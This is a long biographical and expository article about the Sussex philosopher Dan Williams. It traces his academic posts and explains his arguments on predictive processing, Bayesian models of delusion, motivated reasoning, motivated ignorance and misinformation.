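# Dan Williams: philosopher at Sussex and author of Conspicuous Cognition

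## Who is Dan Williams, and what posts has he held?

Dan Williams is a philosopher at the University of Sussex and the author of the Substack newsletter Conspicuous Cognition. He began in the philosophy of cognitive science, with a doctorate on how the brain models and predicts the world. He then turned to the more social question of why people hold beliefs that the evidence doesn't support, and joined the public debate about misinformation. Artificial intelligence has since become another of his regular subjects. In November 2025 he posted a recorded conversation about AI companions with the philosopher Henry Shevlin, and his *Conspicuous Cognition Podcast* covers AI, psychology, evolution and politics.

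Interviewers have mostly asked him about misinformation, and his answers often use two terms. Motivated reasoning is reasoning shaped by a person's wish to reach a certain conclusion, and not only by the evidence. Misinformation is false or misleading information, though narrow definitions cover only fabricated or false content, while broad ones also include selective or slanted content.

One of his main complaints about the research is the gap between the narrow and broad definitions. In The Irish Times' *Awareness of your own biases is the best defence against misinformation* (2025), he objects that researchers often skip the most basic question, what misinformation is, when they report findings such as the percentage of online content that is misinformation or the greater vulnerability of conservatives to it. That percentage depends heavily on what the researchers decided to count, and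 Williams thinks their values and ideology can shape such decisions. He considers the literature valuable, but thinks that reading it uncritically is in many cases almost worse than not reading it at all. In The Good Fight's *Dan Williams on Misinformation* (2025), the political scientist Yascha Mounk interviewed him, and they also discussed whether the word has become too broad.

Williams also thinks many politicians, journalists and academics mostly have cause and effect backwards. Since 2016, the year of the Brexit vote and Donald Trump's first election, they have treated false content as something that infects people who would otherwise believe sensible things. In Nautilus' *What Is Misinformation Doing to Us?* (2022), he said that misinformation makes up a negligible share of what most people in the United States, Britain and northern and western Europe take in, and that the minority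 who consume a lot of it tend to be strong partisans already. He added that there is much less research on other parts of the world, so the claim doesn't extend to them. In *Misinformation is the symptom, not the disease*, he concludes that debunking and censorship will achieve less than their supporters hope.

Even so, Williams told The Irish Times that false and selective information "can be really damaging", in newspapers and pubs as much as on social media. People who think of misinformation as a mind virus will try to eliminate it, but he thinks much of the trouble is "really a mistrust problem", so he wants scientific bodies, broadcasters and other established institutions to win back the trust they have lost. He sees the virus idea on both sides of politics, with people on the right talking about a "woke mind virus" and centre-left liberals talking about populist voters as dupes. He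 thinks both groups imagine that the truth about complicated matters is obvious, when nearly everyone depends on long chains of other people's testimony.

The newspaper concluded that awareness of one's own biases is the best defence. That awareness is hard to achieve because, as Williams had told Nautilus three years earlier, motivated reasoning never feels like motivated reasoning to the person doing it.

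### Cambridge and Antwerp

His full name is Daniel George Williams. He signs his academic papers Daniel Williams and his newsletter Dan Williams.

Williams took an MPhil, a research-oriented master's degree, at Cambridge in 2015, according to a biography on the website of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge research centre that studies artificial intelligence and its consequences. He stayed at the university for his doctorate, as a member of Trinity Hall college. His thesis, *The Mind as a Predictive Modelling Engine* (Williams, 2018), dated 24 August 2018, defended a theory of mental representation (roughly, how a brain state can stand for something in the world) in which the main function of the brain's models is prediction. The Arts and Humanities Research Council, a British public funding body, paid for the work. Richard Holton and Huw Price supervised it,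 according to the speaker biography for a talk Williams gave in May 2026, Network Science Institute's *The Focus on Misinformation in Science and Society* (2026).

From 2018 to 2019 he was a postdoctoral research fellow at the University of Antwerp's Centre for Philosophical Psychology. He then returned to Cambridge as a Junior Research Fellow at Corpus Christi College.

The title "junior research fellow" is little known outside Oxford and Cambridge, where self-governing colleges appoint their own fellows. A college gives the post for a few years to someone who has just finished a doctorate or is about to. The fellow has few teaching duties and can spend most of the time on research of their own choosing. The post is a step towards a permanent job. Another philosopher, Farbod Akhlaghi, followed the usual path. On PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, he lists a doctorate at Oxford,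 a junior research fellowship at Christ's College, Cambridge, and then an assistant professorship in Dublin.

If Williams went straight from Antwerp to Corpus Christi, his fellowship there began in 2019. He was still at Cambridge in September 2022, when Nautilus described him as a philosopher there.

He changed subject during this period or earlier. In his Junior Research Fellow biography on the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence site, his main topic is human irrationality and the social purposes it may serve. The philosophy of cognitive science and AI comes second, as something he "also" works on, with a special interest in probabilistic models of the mind.

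One co-written article in his PhilPeople list connects the two interests. It is about computational psychiatry, which explains mental disorders with mathematical models of how the brain weighs evidence. Williams and his co-author grant that this approach has real attractions, but argue that researchers who use it tend to focus on abstract, general-purpose processes of inference and so are likely to miss many of the distinctive ways a human mind can break down. They use psychosis as their example and draw attention to its social side. Williams had earlier written his thesis on the brain as a modelling engine, but by then he was arguing that a general account of inference leaves out much of what is peculiar to people.

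### Sussex

After Cambridge, Williams moved to a teaching post in philosophy at Sussex. An undated author page at the Boston Review, the American magazine for which he reviewed *Foolproof*, has him there as a lecturer. (*Foolproof* is a book by the psychologist Sander van der Linden, who compares misinformation to a viral infection and believes he has a vaccine, so it was a natural target.)

A lectureship is usually the first long-term academic post in Britain. A lecturer teaches, supervises dissertations and does research, and can expect to rise to senior lecturer or reader and perhaps to professor. The nearest American equivalent is an assistant professorship, and several British universities now use the American titles. Sussex appears to be one of them. According to her University of Sussex profile, Sarah Sawyer, a professor in the same department as Williams, was a senior lecturer there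 until 2018. The department's current staff, apart from those who have retired, are all assistant, associate or full professors. Williams has therefore most likely held the same job under two titles, "Lecturer" and "Assistant Professor", rather than been promoted from one to the other.

Williams is an Assistant Professor of Philosophy at the University of Sussex, according to the university's staff list and his May 2026 Network Science Institute biography. However, Public Seminar, a journal of The New School, listed him as an Associate Professor in October 2025.

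Sussex suits Williams's background because Andy Clark, one of the best-known advocates of predictive processing (the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and corrects itself when the predictions fail), is Professor of Cognitive Philosophy in the same department. Williams's academic work there also extends to AI. He and Sawyer supervise a doctoral student, Andrew Phipps, who is writing on the ethics of emotional responses to AI systems. Williams discussed a similar subject in a recorded conversation with Shevlin about AI friends, romantic partners and "grief bots".

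### The tie to the Leverhulme Centre

Williams is also an Associate Fellow of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a position he lists alongside his Sussex post in his 2026 biography at the Network Science Institute.

An associate fellowship of this kind is best understood as an affiliation with a centre for a researcher whose main job is elsewhere. Tom McClelland lists the same title on PhilPeople alongside a lectureship in another Cambridge department. John Zerilli holds it while working in Edinburgh as a Chancellor's Fellow, a post equivalent to assistant professor, according to the Centre for Technomoral Futures. There is no sign that Williams has ever held a salaried research job at the Leverhulme Centre, and it would be a mistake to count the title as another postdoctoral post.

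The centre's website is likely to confuse readers because its biography of him is years out of date and still lists him as "currently" at Corpus Christi. The biography does show that he was already associated with the centre when he was a Junior Research Fellow, well before he began publishing conversations about AI.

### The book he announced

According to that old biography on the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence site, Williams was writing a book whose thesis was that many apparent failures of human reason are socially strategic, meaning that they help people get what they want from others at some cost to truth and impartiality. He meant to apply this idea widely, from self-deception and confabulation (giving sincere but invented explanations of one's own behaviour) to conformity, confirmation bias, and religious and ideological belief.

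The book does not seem to have come out. The Irish Times introduced him in August 2025 as the author of a Substack, and no book appears in the speaker biography of May 2026 either. It is unclear whether he has abandoned the book or only postponed it.

Williams did publish the idea in journal articles. "Socially adaptive belief" (*Mind & Language*, 2020) is the closest to the announced thesis. In the abstract on PhilPeople, Williams defends the hypothesis that people sometimes form beliefs because they unconsciously expect those beliefs to have good effects on others. A later article in *Economics & Philosophy* extended the argument from individuals to the market, and to the media companies and online personalities who profit by supplying partisans with justifications. He was summarising this later article for Nautilus in 2022 when he called the panic over misinformation misguided.

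## What did he argue about the predictive brain?

Williams thought predictive processing gave the best available account of how a brain could represent the world, but he thought it fell well short of the complete theory of the mind that its keenest supporters promised. He began publishing his reasons before he finished his doctorate.

### How the theory works

A brain has no direct access to the outside world. It has only the signals that arrive from the eyes, ears, skin and internal organs, and these are noisy and ambiguous. The same patch of light on the retina can come from a small object nearby or a large one further off, so the brain has to work backwards from effects to probable causes. On the Bayesian brain view, it does this roughly as probability theory prescribes, by combining prior expectations with new evidence. The rule is Bayes' theorem:

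P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here H is a hypothesis about the world and E is the evidence. The probability of H given E depends on how probable H was beforehand, P(H), and how probable E would be if H were true, P(E | H). Dividing by P(E), the overall probability of the evidence, makes the probabilities of all the rival hypotheses add up to 1.

The exact calculation can take far too long when there are many hypotheses. Predictive processing is a proposal about how the brain gets close to the right answer without it. Williams (2017), in *Predictive Processing and the Representation Wars*, starts from the generative model, an internal model of how causes in the world produce sensory data. The brain uses this model to predict the signals it is about to receive, then compares the prediction with what arrives. Only the mismatch, called the prediction error, travels further into the system,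 and the brain revises its estimate of what is out there to reduce that error.

The size of the revision depends on precision, which measures how reliable a piece of information is (technically, it is 1 divided by the variance). Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Someone reaches for a cup in a dim room. Their brain's prior estimate is that the cup is 10 inches away, with precision 3. A glance suggests 14 inches, but the light is poor, so the glance has precision 1. The prediction error is 4 inches. The glance supplies one of the four units of precision in total, so the estimate moves by a quarter of the error:

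10 + (1/4)(14 − 10) = 11

If the light were good and the two precisions changed places, the same glance would move the estimate to 13.

A real brain would repeat this at many levels. Low levels of the visual system deal with edges and shading, which change quickly, and higher levels deal with more stable things such as faces and houses. Each level predicts the activity of the level below and receives the errors back. The system also learns when its sources are less reliable, as vision is at night. Over time the errors reshape the connections between neurons, which is how the brain acquires its generative model.

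A second way to get rid of an error is to change the signal. According to the theory, a person moves an arm because the brain predicts the sensations the arm would send from its new position, and reflexes then move the arm until the prediction comes true. This is called active inference, and it lets supporters describe perception and action as one process.

### Three ideas from Kenneth Craik

In a 1943 book, long before anyone talked about predictive processing, the Cambridge psychologist and philosopher Kenneth Craik suggested that an organism might carry a "small-scale model" of reality in its head. He argued that such a model would let the organism react to situations before they arose. Williams built his thesis on three of Craik's ideas and developed them using recent neuroscience and machine learning.

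One idea is that mental representations are models that resemble their targets in structure. Williams explains this with maps, including the map of the London Underground. The marks don't look like stations, but the relations among the marks match some of the relations among the stations, such as their order along each line. The map doesn't preserve other relations, such as exact distances, but this doesn't make it a worse map.

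A map can also be wrong. If a printer swaps two stations on the Central line, the result is still a map of the Underground, because passengers use it to get around the Underground, but anyone who relies on that part will get off at the wrong stop. A map can therefore represent the Underground inaccurately, since its use determines what it represents and its accuracy depends on how well it matches the network. Accuracy also comes in degrees, since a map with one pair of stations swapped is more accurate than a map with ten.

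On the common view in neuroscience, by contrast, a brain state represents whatever reliably sets it off. If a fox on a dark night sets off someone's "dog" state, it is not obvious why this counts as mistaking the fox for a dog, since the state might represent both dogs and foxes in the dark. Philosophers who favour this view have proposed answers, but they have to add something to the basic idea.

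Resemblance has a well-known difficulty of its own, since one thing can resemble another without representing it, as two eggs do. For much of the twentieth century philosophers regarded similarity theories as a dead end, and Williams cheerfully calls his own view a heresy. He answers that the brain *uses* the resemblance. In "From Symbols to Icons", he and Lincoln Colling make the case for the return of resemblance in neuroscience, after decades in which many theorists had compared mental representations to sentences.

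The brain uses its model to predict, which is the next of Craik's ideas. Williams argues that perceiving, acting, learning and imagining all depend on predicting well, and that predicting well depends on how closely the model matches the causes of the brain's input. The model's accuracy is therefore part of any full explanation of why the person succeeds or fails.

Craik's remaining idea comes from cybernetics, the study of control systems. A brain's basic job is to regulate the body, keeping things like temperature and blood sugar within the range needed for survival. It needs to model only the aspects of the world that matter for that job. A rabbit and a hawk in the same field would model it very differently, and each would leave most of it out.

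### Does such a brain represent anything?

Many philosophers and psychologists accept that the brain is a regulator and conclude that we should stop talking about inner representations. Andy Clark, who later became Williams's colleague at Sussex, called this dispute the "representation wars" and suggested that predictive processing could end it. Williams agreed, but he presented the opposing case at length before answering it.

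The philosopher William Ramsey challenges scientists who call all sorts of brain activity "representation" to show that the activity really does a representation's job. Michael Anderson and Tony Chemero apply this challenge to predictive processing. A falling barometer predicts a storm in the sense that the two go together, while a weather forecaster predicts it by reasoning from a theory of the atmosphere. Anderson and Chemero argue that the evidence shows only the first kind of prediction in the brain, and that theorists then assume the second without justification.

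Content also poses an old puzzle, because no one has given a generally accepted, purely physical explanation of what makes a pattern of neural activity about dogs rather than something else or nothing. A sceptic can fairly ask why a mature science should rest on a property that no one can locate in nature.

The most troubling objection for Williams starts from his own premises. If brains evolved to keep bodies alive, there is no reason to expect them to build a neutral copy of the world, and the organism's needs will shape the whole model. Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues write that if the brain is a scientist, it is "a crooked and fraudulent scientist". Such a model may not resemble anything that exists independently of the organism.

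Williams answers the demand for a job description by drawing on the philosopher Paweł Gładziejewski. The brain uses a generative model much as people use maps. The model guides action, and it can run ahead of the input or apart from it, as a traveller can plan a route before setting out. Prediction errors also let the brain detect faults in the model. Williams adds that the barometer interpretation leaves open the main question of how the brain anticipates its input so well.

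As for the crooked scientist, he points out that scientific models are still models even though they too are selective and idealised. A predator's distance relative to how fast a particular animal can run is an objective fact, even though it matters only to that animal. This seems right, since being more interested in some facts than others doesn't make them invented.

He is less convincing on content. He argues that in a structural model, the same physical structure fixes what the model represents and drives the brain's processing, so it is up to neuroscience to explain content. But he concedes that such models probably lack the determinate meanings that sentences have, and that two people's models will never have quite the same content. He accepts this because he thinks scientific theories don't have to match everyday intuitions about meaning. This may not satisfy readers who think two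 people can sometimes believe exactly the same thing.

In *Predictive processing and the representation wars: a victory for the eliminativist (via fictionalism)*, Downey agrees with Williams that the wars should end, but argues that the anti-representational side has won. On this view, theorists can drop most of the theory's talk of representation and treat whatever they can't do without as a useful fiction. Hohwy is closer to Williams, arguing in *Hierarchical inference and the recapitulating, self-evidencing, slowing brain* that brains can't minimise prediction error without representing, even though evolution didn't select them for representing as such.

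In *Pragmatism and the predictive mind* (2018), Williams calls prediction error minimisation "narcissistic" because it serves the organism's own upkeep. He argues that it therefore can't explain why thoughts are subject to standards of correctness, and that the explanation lies outside the brain, in the community of people who hold one another to those standards.

### Concepts that don't fit in the hierarchy

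Supporters have described predictive processing as a theory of perception, action and everything mental in between. In *Predictive coding and thought*, Williams tests that claim on ordinary conceptual thinking and finds two things the theory can't accommodate.

He calls the first of them generality, meaning that people can think about anything, at any scale. On the usual account, beliefs sit at the high levels of the brain's hierarchy, which represent large, slow-moving things. Beliefs about tiny, fast-moving things should then be impossible, yet physicists have beliefs about electrons. The reply that such thoughts reactivate the low levels fails, because a blind person can think about patches of light. People can also think about the number 3, which causes nothing and so can't help to predict any sensory signal.

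Williams questions whether "higher" can just mean more abstract, as a defender might reply, because it is unclear where thoughts about electrons, Paris and the England football team's defensive strategy would sit, or what principle would place them there. He also points out that levels which aren't neighbours can influence one another only through the levels in between, while thought isn't restricted in this way. For example, anyone can wonder how the laws of physics would have to change for an elephant to outrun light.

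*Concepts as plug & play devices* (2023) supports the premise. People can combine nearly any concepts they have, as in "a violent introvert five-foot-tall pianist", whereas the brain's map of space can represent only spatial relations and not, say, relative rents. That contrast is a little awkward for Williams too, since maps were his favourite example of how the mind represents. However, the thesis leaves open how much of the mind its account explains, and what part language and other public symbols play.

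His other objection concerns compositionality, the way the meaning of a thought depends on its parts and how they fit together. Anyone who can think that Bob loves Ben can also think that Ben loves Bob. According to Williams, the generative models in predictive processing are probabilistic graphical models, networks of variables whose links show which ones depend directly on which others. These can represent facts and how probable each one is. In this respect they have the expressive power of propositional logic, which deals in whole statements. He argues that human thought needs at least first-order logic, which also has objects, relations, and words like "all" and "some".

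For example, to represent who loves whom among three people (counting self-love), a network needs nine variables, one for each ordered pair. With a fourth person, it needs sixteen. But someone who has the concept of love needs nothing new, and can think directly that everybody loves somebody.

Clark had argued that layered models deal with this old worry, because prediction-driven learning in many layers separates causes that operate at different scales of space and time. Williams grants that layers are powerful, but argues that a layered network still consists of variables with values, so adding layers doesn't expand what it can express.

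He then considers whether defenders could keep the general idea that the brain minimises prediction error but drop the graphical models. Some cognitive scientists already prefer probabilistic programs, which handle uncertainty and have the expressive power of richer logics. Williams likes this work, but thinks that dropping the graphical models would remove most of the theory's content. If almost any mechanism can count as minimising prediction error, the theory no longer explains why the mind works one way rather than another.

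Defenders could instead credit language. Clark has suggested that human thought inherits its systematic structure from the grammar of the languages people speak, which would explain why animals with a similar cortex don't seem to think about abstract subjects such as postmodernism. One of Williams's worries is that young children appear to have rich intuitive theories of physics and psychology before they can talk, and it is hard to see how they could learn a language without already having an equally expressive system of thought. The other is that if language restructures how the brain processes information, defenders have given up the architecture they started with.

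In *Predictive minds can think*, Rappe (2022) replies to both objections. Her main point about compositionality is that people are aware only of the conscious results of their thinking, not the process, so the process may lack the compositional structure found in the results. This is a fair warning against inferring the structure of the process from its results, but she still has to explain how a process without that structure reliably produces results that have it.

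Retreating to a general principle also became less attractive after Williams examined the support for it. Many supporters derive the general principle from the free energy principle, associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, which states that anything that maintains itself against disorder must minimise free energy. Free energy is a mathematical quantity that, under simplifying assumptions, amounts to long-run prediction error. Williams had relied on this background in 2017 while declining to assess it. In *Is the Brain an Organ for Prediction Error Minimization?* (2020), he argues that the derivation fails, and he developed the argument in *Is the brain an organ for free energy minimisation?* (2021).

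Williams argues that "minimise" changes meaning during the argument. A candle flame (not his example) keeps its shape for hours, so a physicist can describe it as staying within its expected states without inferring that it calculates anything. If the principle holds for every self-organising system, Williams argues, it gives no reason to think that brains in particular carry out the minimising. He denies that first principles guarantee the theories of the brain inspired by the mathematics, but not that some of those theories are good. Sprevak (2024), in *Predictive coding I*, likewise finds that the theory's ambitions range from cell biology to conscious experience while its content is still unsettled.

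### Delusions and the irrational brain

Williams also tested the idea of the predictive brain against delusions. In Capgras delusion, a patient believes that an identical-looking impostor has replaced someone they love. According to the leading account in computational psychiatry, such beliefs arise because the brain gives sensory data too much precision. In the earlier illustration, a brain that gave its dim glance a precision of 9 would have raised its estimate from 10 inches to 13 on poor evidence. In psychosis, on this account, trivial events keep producing prediction errors that seem to need explaining, and the patient arrives at an extraordinary explanation.

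In *Hierarchical Bayesian Models of Delusion*, Williams (2018) makes two criticisms of these models. The first is again about scale. People with delusional parasitosis believe that tiny parasites infest their bodies, which is odd if beliefs belong to levels that represent large things. The second, more fundamental criticism is that it makes little sense to explain delusion as Bayesian inference gone wrong if healthy belief isn't Bayesian. Williams finds the Bayesian account plausible for perception and movement, but thinks that ordinary beliefs come from a "complex stew" that includes bias, self-deception and the wish to send other people the right signals.

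The psychiatric researcher Phil Corlett replied within the month in *A Reply to Dan Williams on Hierarchical Bayesian Models of Delusions* (Corlett, 2018). He admits that the hierarchy is "thus far poorly specified", but says that no one meant high-level beliefs to be only about large things. On the other criticism, he says that the models require only approximate inference and leave room for bias. For example, if someone places some value on keeping their existing beliefs, a Bayesian model will predict that they update too little.

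In *Biased Belief in the Bayesian Brain* (2019), Ben Tappin and Stephen Gadsby sympathise with Williams's conclusion but think that his main evidence doesn't support it. He cited the backfire effect, in which people become more confident in a belief after seeing evidence against it. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter had looked for this effect on 52 political issues with more than 10,000 subjects and found hardly any. Williams also cited confirmation bias, but a person with good grounds for a belief *should* be warier of a source that contradicts it, and formal models support this. Studies of motivated reasoning often have a similar flaw, because people with different political loyalties also start with different beliefs, and it is hard to tell which of these is shaping their reasoning.

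In *Response to Ben Tappin and Stephen Gadsby* (2019), Williams calls their paper "annoyingly good" and accepts that his arguments "were no good". Because a Bayesian model can fit any data with enough adjustment, he asks instead which findings should make one *less confident* in such models. He picks an experiment in which researchers recorded people's beliefs about their own intelligence and attractiveness, then gave them real scores and ratings. People who received good news revised their beliefs much as Bayes' theorem prescribes, with some optimism, but those who received bad news revised theirs erratically, and some would pay to avoid hearing more.

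People's willingness to pay for ignorance is the most telling evidence, because someone who wants only to be right has no reason to do so. A Bayesian could add the comfort of a flattering belief to the model as another thing people value, but would then be conceding Williams's point that desires help determine what people believe.

He returned to delusions in *Bayesian Psychiatry and the Social Focus of Delusions* (2020), written with the neuroscientist Marcella Montagnese. They start from the fact that nearly all delusions concern the patient's place among other people, and that the most common are about persecution. A general fault in weighing evidence should produce delusions about every topic. The evidence for a general fault is also thin. In a well-known task, people draw beads and judge whether they come from a jar that is 85% red or one that is 85% black. Patients with psychosis tend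 to decide after fewer beads than other people, but the difference often disappears once researchers allow for general cognitive ability.

Some Bayesians reply that other people are especially hard to interpret, so social reasoning fails first. That might explain confusion about other people, but not the conviction that they are plotting. Williams and Montagnese remark that astrologers are unreliable, yet nobody takes them for conspirators. They suggest keeping the Bayesian account but applying it to a mind that evolved to detect social threats. Overlooking a real enemy can do far more harm than suspecting a friend, so such a mind would lean towards suspicion, especially in someone who was exploited early in life.

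Despite these objections, *A review and integration of models on delusion maintenance* (2026) still gives Bayesian accounts a prominent place, with faulty precision at their centre. It describes the hierarchy as running from concrete to abstract, which avoids the crude version of the parasite problem, though a belief about insects under one's skin is not abstract.

By 2020 Williams had moved from delusions to irrationality in general. *Epistemic Irrationality in the Bayesian Brain* (Williams 2020) proposes a way out of the stalemate with Tappin and Gadsby. Single experiments settle little, because defenders of the Bayesian brain can always adjust a model's assumptions, so Williams asks what would make a mind irrational and whether a Bayesian brain could have those features. He names four sources of irrationality. Thinking uses time and energy, so brains take shortcuts. Evolution produces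 designs that work but aren't ideal. People's motives affect their conclusions. And when one kind of mistake does more harm than another, as in telling enemies from friends, a mind may do better by erring towards the less harmful one.

*Can Bayesian Models of Cognition Show That We Are (Epistemically) Rational?* (2023) reaches a related conclusion by a different argument. It argues that because these models rely on approximations, even a successful one can't show that people are rational by Bayes' standard. If so, Corlett and others have less reason to take comfort in the word "approximate".

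Of the four sources, Williams later wrote most about motives. In his reply to Tappin and Gadsby, he had already listed group identities, along with emotions and desires, among the things that shape belief. In his next papers, he asked what people stand to gain from others by holding certain beliefs.

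## Why does he think people seek out biased beliefs and misinformation?

Williams argues that people often want to hold a belief for reasons unrelated to its truth, and that most of these reasons are social. They then look for material that makes the belief respectable. Some of it is false, but much of it is accurate and one-sided. He developed this view in three papers that appeared online between 2020 and 2022, then defended it against critics who doubted that such wishes explained much.

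### Beliefs that please other people

The philosopher Frank Ramsey described beliefs as maps by which we steer, which gives us a reason to want them to be accurate. In Cardiff University's *The Social Roots of Irrationality* (2022), Williams adds that other people also look at our beliefs and treat us better or worse because of them.

In *Socially adaptive belief*, Williams (2020) hypothesizes that people hold some beliefs because of their likely effect on others, which he calls socially adaptive beliefs. One premise is that people depend on the goodwill of others for nearly everything, and that others give or withhold it partly according to what a person believes. Another is that others frequently reward groundless beliefs and punish reasonable ones. For example, a villager who doubts the village religion may lose his friends even if he has the better argument. The hypothesis also depends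 on the mind being able to anticipate these reactions without the person noticing.

Some biased beliefs help people persuade others. The biologist Robert Trivers proposed that we deceive ourselves to deceive others better, as when a job candidate who overrates her talents describes them with conviction. Other beliefs signal loyalty to a group. An odd doctrine can signal loyalty better than an obvious truth, because outsiders have no reason to hold it and will think less of anyone who does.

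Williams largely rejects an older view in psychology that self-deception protects the believer's self-image or peace of mind. He thinks the right explanation matters in practice because people cannot stop reality from being painful, but they can change what they reward one another for believing.

In Hear This Idea's *Dan Williams on Political Misinformation, Self-Delusion, and Signalling*, Williams explains why people adopt biased beliefs when it might seem simpler to keep accurate ones private and pretend to their neighbours. He says that lying takes effort and feels inauthentic, while an accurate private opinion about climate change is worth very little to a person who can't affect climate policy. He accepts that pretending is also common. In one poll, 62% of Democrats said they would rather a giant meteor ended all human life than see Donald Trump re-elected in 2020, and Williams doubts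 that more than a handful meant it.

He suggests some ways to recognise a belief that serves as a signal. It is specific to one group, its holders advertise it, it is strongest among those with most to gain by proving their loyalty, and it has surprisingly little effect on how they otherwise behave. His example of the last feature is Pizzagate, the 2016 conspiracy theory that senior Democrats were running a trafficking ring from the basement of a Washington pizzeria. Of its tens of thousands of supporters, only one seems to have gone to check or called the police, while most left one-star reviews.

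Pizzagate supports Williams's argument less than it seems to. Someone who says traffickers are holding victims in a restaurant's basement, and responds by writing a review of the restaurant, may not fully believe it. The example shows that social rewards affect what people say, but his argument requires that they affect what people think.

### Knowledge that people would rather not have

In 1957 the economist Anthony Downs argued that voters are ignorant because becoming well informed takes hours and one vote almost never decides an election. Williams (2020), in *Motivated ignorance, rationality, and democratic politics*, points to a different reason for ignorance, which is that having the knowledge can itself have drawbacks.

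The distinction is easier to see in symbols (which are not his). Let *b* be the benefit of knowing something, *a* the cost of acquiring the knowledge and *p* the cost of possessing it. Finding out is worthwhile only if

b > a + p

In Downs's case, *a* is already bigger than *b*. In what Williams calls motivated ignorance, *p* is the obstacle, and the person would stay ignorant even if the information took no money or effort to get. Many people at risk of Huntington's disease, an inherited and fatal brain disorder, turn down free, accurate, anonymous tests. Here *a* is close to zero, so it can't explain why they refuse.

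The drawback of knowing something can be private, as when someone avoids evidence of a spouse's affair because they would feel bound to leave if they knew. It can also depend on other people. A union leader may choose not to ask the members whether they would accept management's offer, because she bargains better if she really doesn't know.

Williams applies this to voters who reject the scientific consensus on climate change. One voter's beliefs won't alter the climate, so *b* is tiny. Where a community treats scepticism as a sign of membership, *p* may include the loss of friends and standing. Staying ignorant is then practically rational, because it serves the person's goals, although it is a bad way to find out what is true. Most people in this position don't know they are avoiding anything.

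Since everyone else has the same incentives, the result can be a catastrophe that no one chose. In *Motivated Ignorance*, Williams calls this a "tragedy of the epistemic commons", by analogy with a shared pasture that each herder has reason to overgraze.

He gives good reasons to think Downs's account isn't enough. If voters were merely uninformed, their mistakes should scatter randomly around the truth, but the mistakes lean in particular directions. Many badly misinformed people also follow politics closely and care deeply about it. Research by the legal scholar Dan Kahan found that political identity predicts what Americans believe about climate change well, while scientific literacy hardly predicts it. The people who did best on tests of careful reasoning were the most polarised. Williams told Hear This Idea that some beliefs are so stupid that "you have to be really intelligent to believe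 them", since it takes ingenuity to defend them.

A factual claim can become a badge of group membership when people dislike the remedy associated with it. If the usual answer to climate change is government regulation, people who hate regulation have a motive to deny that there is a problem. Williams therefore suggests that campaigners present the problem separately from any particular solution and look for respected members of the sceptical group who are willing to dissent. He doubts that more information will help much when ignorance is motivated. Yet he mentions in a footnote that Michael Ranney and Dav Clark raised acceptance of climate change across the political spectrum, at least temporarily, by explaining how it works and giving people selected statistics. That result is hard to reconcile with the idea that those people were avoiding the knowledge.

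### A market in justifications

Wanting a belief isn't enough to produce it. No amount of money could get someone to believe that the moon is made of cheese. Williams (2022), in *The marketplace of rationalizations*, makes this limit the basis of an economic argument:

1. Large numbers of people want to hold the same beliefs, often ones that favour their group.
2. They can hold them only if they find reasons that seem to show the beliefs are true.
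3. Convincing reasons take time and skill to produce, and some people are much better at it than others.
4. People will reward those who supply them.

Williams thinks people often get others to do their motivated reasoning for them, much as most people eat food that someone else has grown. So some people will specialise in supplying justifications and compete for customers. Psychologists had mostly studied motivated reasoning as something individuals do in their own heads.

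If a newspaper reports that a Republican senator took bribes, a radio host's Republican listeners will find it harder to keep believing, as they want to, that their party deserves power. They will therefore value a good justification for that belief more. The host can provide one without lying, by reminding them of a Democrat who did worse, or by going through the newspaper's past mistakes and leaving out its successes. Williams compares this work to a defence lawyer's. He cites a study by Riccardo Puglisi and James Snyder, who found that newspapers with mainly Democratic readers gave more coverage to Republican scandals, while those with mainly Republican readers gave more to Democratic ones.

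Listeners may pay the host by subscribing. They also give him attention, which he can sell to advertisers, and admiration. Williams emphasizes admiration because so much political commentary comes from people who aren't paid for it. Since listeners can't judge a justification before they hear it, they go by the host's reputation for having good ones. The host can't rely on that reputation forever, because anyone can start a rival channel.

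Neither side would describe the exchange this way. The listeners think they are getting the news, and the host very likely thinks he is giving it to them. A claim the listeners recognised as false would be useless to them because it couldn't justify anything. So if the host relies on falsehoods, he also needs to give his audience reasons to distrust anyone who might correct him. Rush Limbaugh, a real talk-radio host, told his listeners that government, academia, science and the media were "the Four Corners of Deceit".

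Williams's best evidence that a host doesn't create his audience's demand for biased content comes from Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro, who found that the slant of American newspapers followed the politics of their readers, not their owners. Once they allowed for geography and audience, two papers with the same owner were no more alike in slant than two picked at random. Williams also argues that American news became more partisan largely after the electorate had divided. He accepts, though, that hosts also influence their audiences and can increase demand by making listeners angrier.

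Williams concludes that partisans hold many policy views lightly and mainly want justifications for the belief that their own side should win. Under Trump, Republican voters largely went along with big changes in the party's positions on trade and foreign policy, while right-wing media continued to present Democrats as a threat. Economists who model slanted news usually miss this distinction because they assume that customers like whatever agrees with their existing opinions.

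Williams calls the article speculative and says someone should build a mathematical model of such markets. His examples show that the media behave as his theory predicts, but they don't show that the customers want justifications. A listener who tunes in because he honestly thinks the host is reliable would look much the same as one who wants justifications.

### Different wishes, or just different starting points?

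That possibility is the main objection to the account. Suppose two people want only to know whether crime rose last year, and both start out 50% confident that it did. One thinks a certain newspaper gets such questions right nine times out of ten, whichever way the answer goes. The other thinks it does no better than a coin toss. The newspaper reports that crime rose. By Bayes' theorem, the first person should now be 90% confident and the second should stay at 50%. They now disagree sharply, even though neither was influenced by what they wanted to be true.

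Ben Tappin had already raised this problem in his exchange with Williams about the Bayesian brain, and he raised it again with colleagues in 2020. Williams describes the problem at length in *The case for partisan motivated reasoning* (2023) and concedes much of it.

The standard experiments on partisan bias give everyone the same information and vary only which side it favours. The psychologist Peter Ditto and colleagues pooled 51 of them, with more than 18,000 participants, and found bias among both Democrats and Republicans. In one experiment, liberals and conservatives judged the same protest differently depending on whether the researchers described it as anti-abortion or pro-gay-rights. But changing the cause also changes which of a person's existing beliefs are relevant. Someone who thinks anti-abortion protesters are peaceful will interpret an ambiguous scuffle accordingly. These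 experiments therefore can't separate the effects of partisans' wishes from the effects of their prior beliefs.

Williams admits that the evidence "appears to be weak". This was awkward for him because his paper on motivated ignorance had relied heavily on research by Kahan, whose experiments are among those in question. The psychologist Keith Stanovich had offered a possible defence, suggesting that the earlier beliefs were themselves products of motivated reasoning. Williams replies that they may well be, but that the experiments don't show where people got them.

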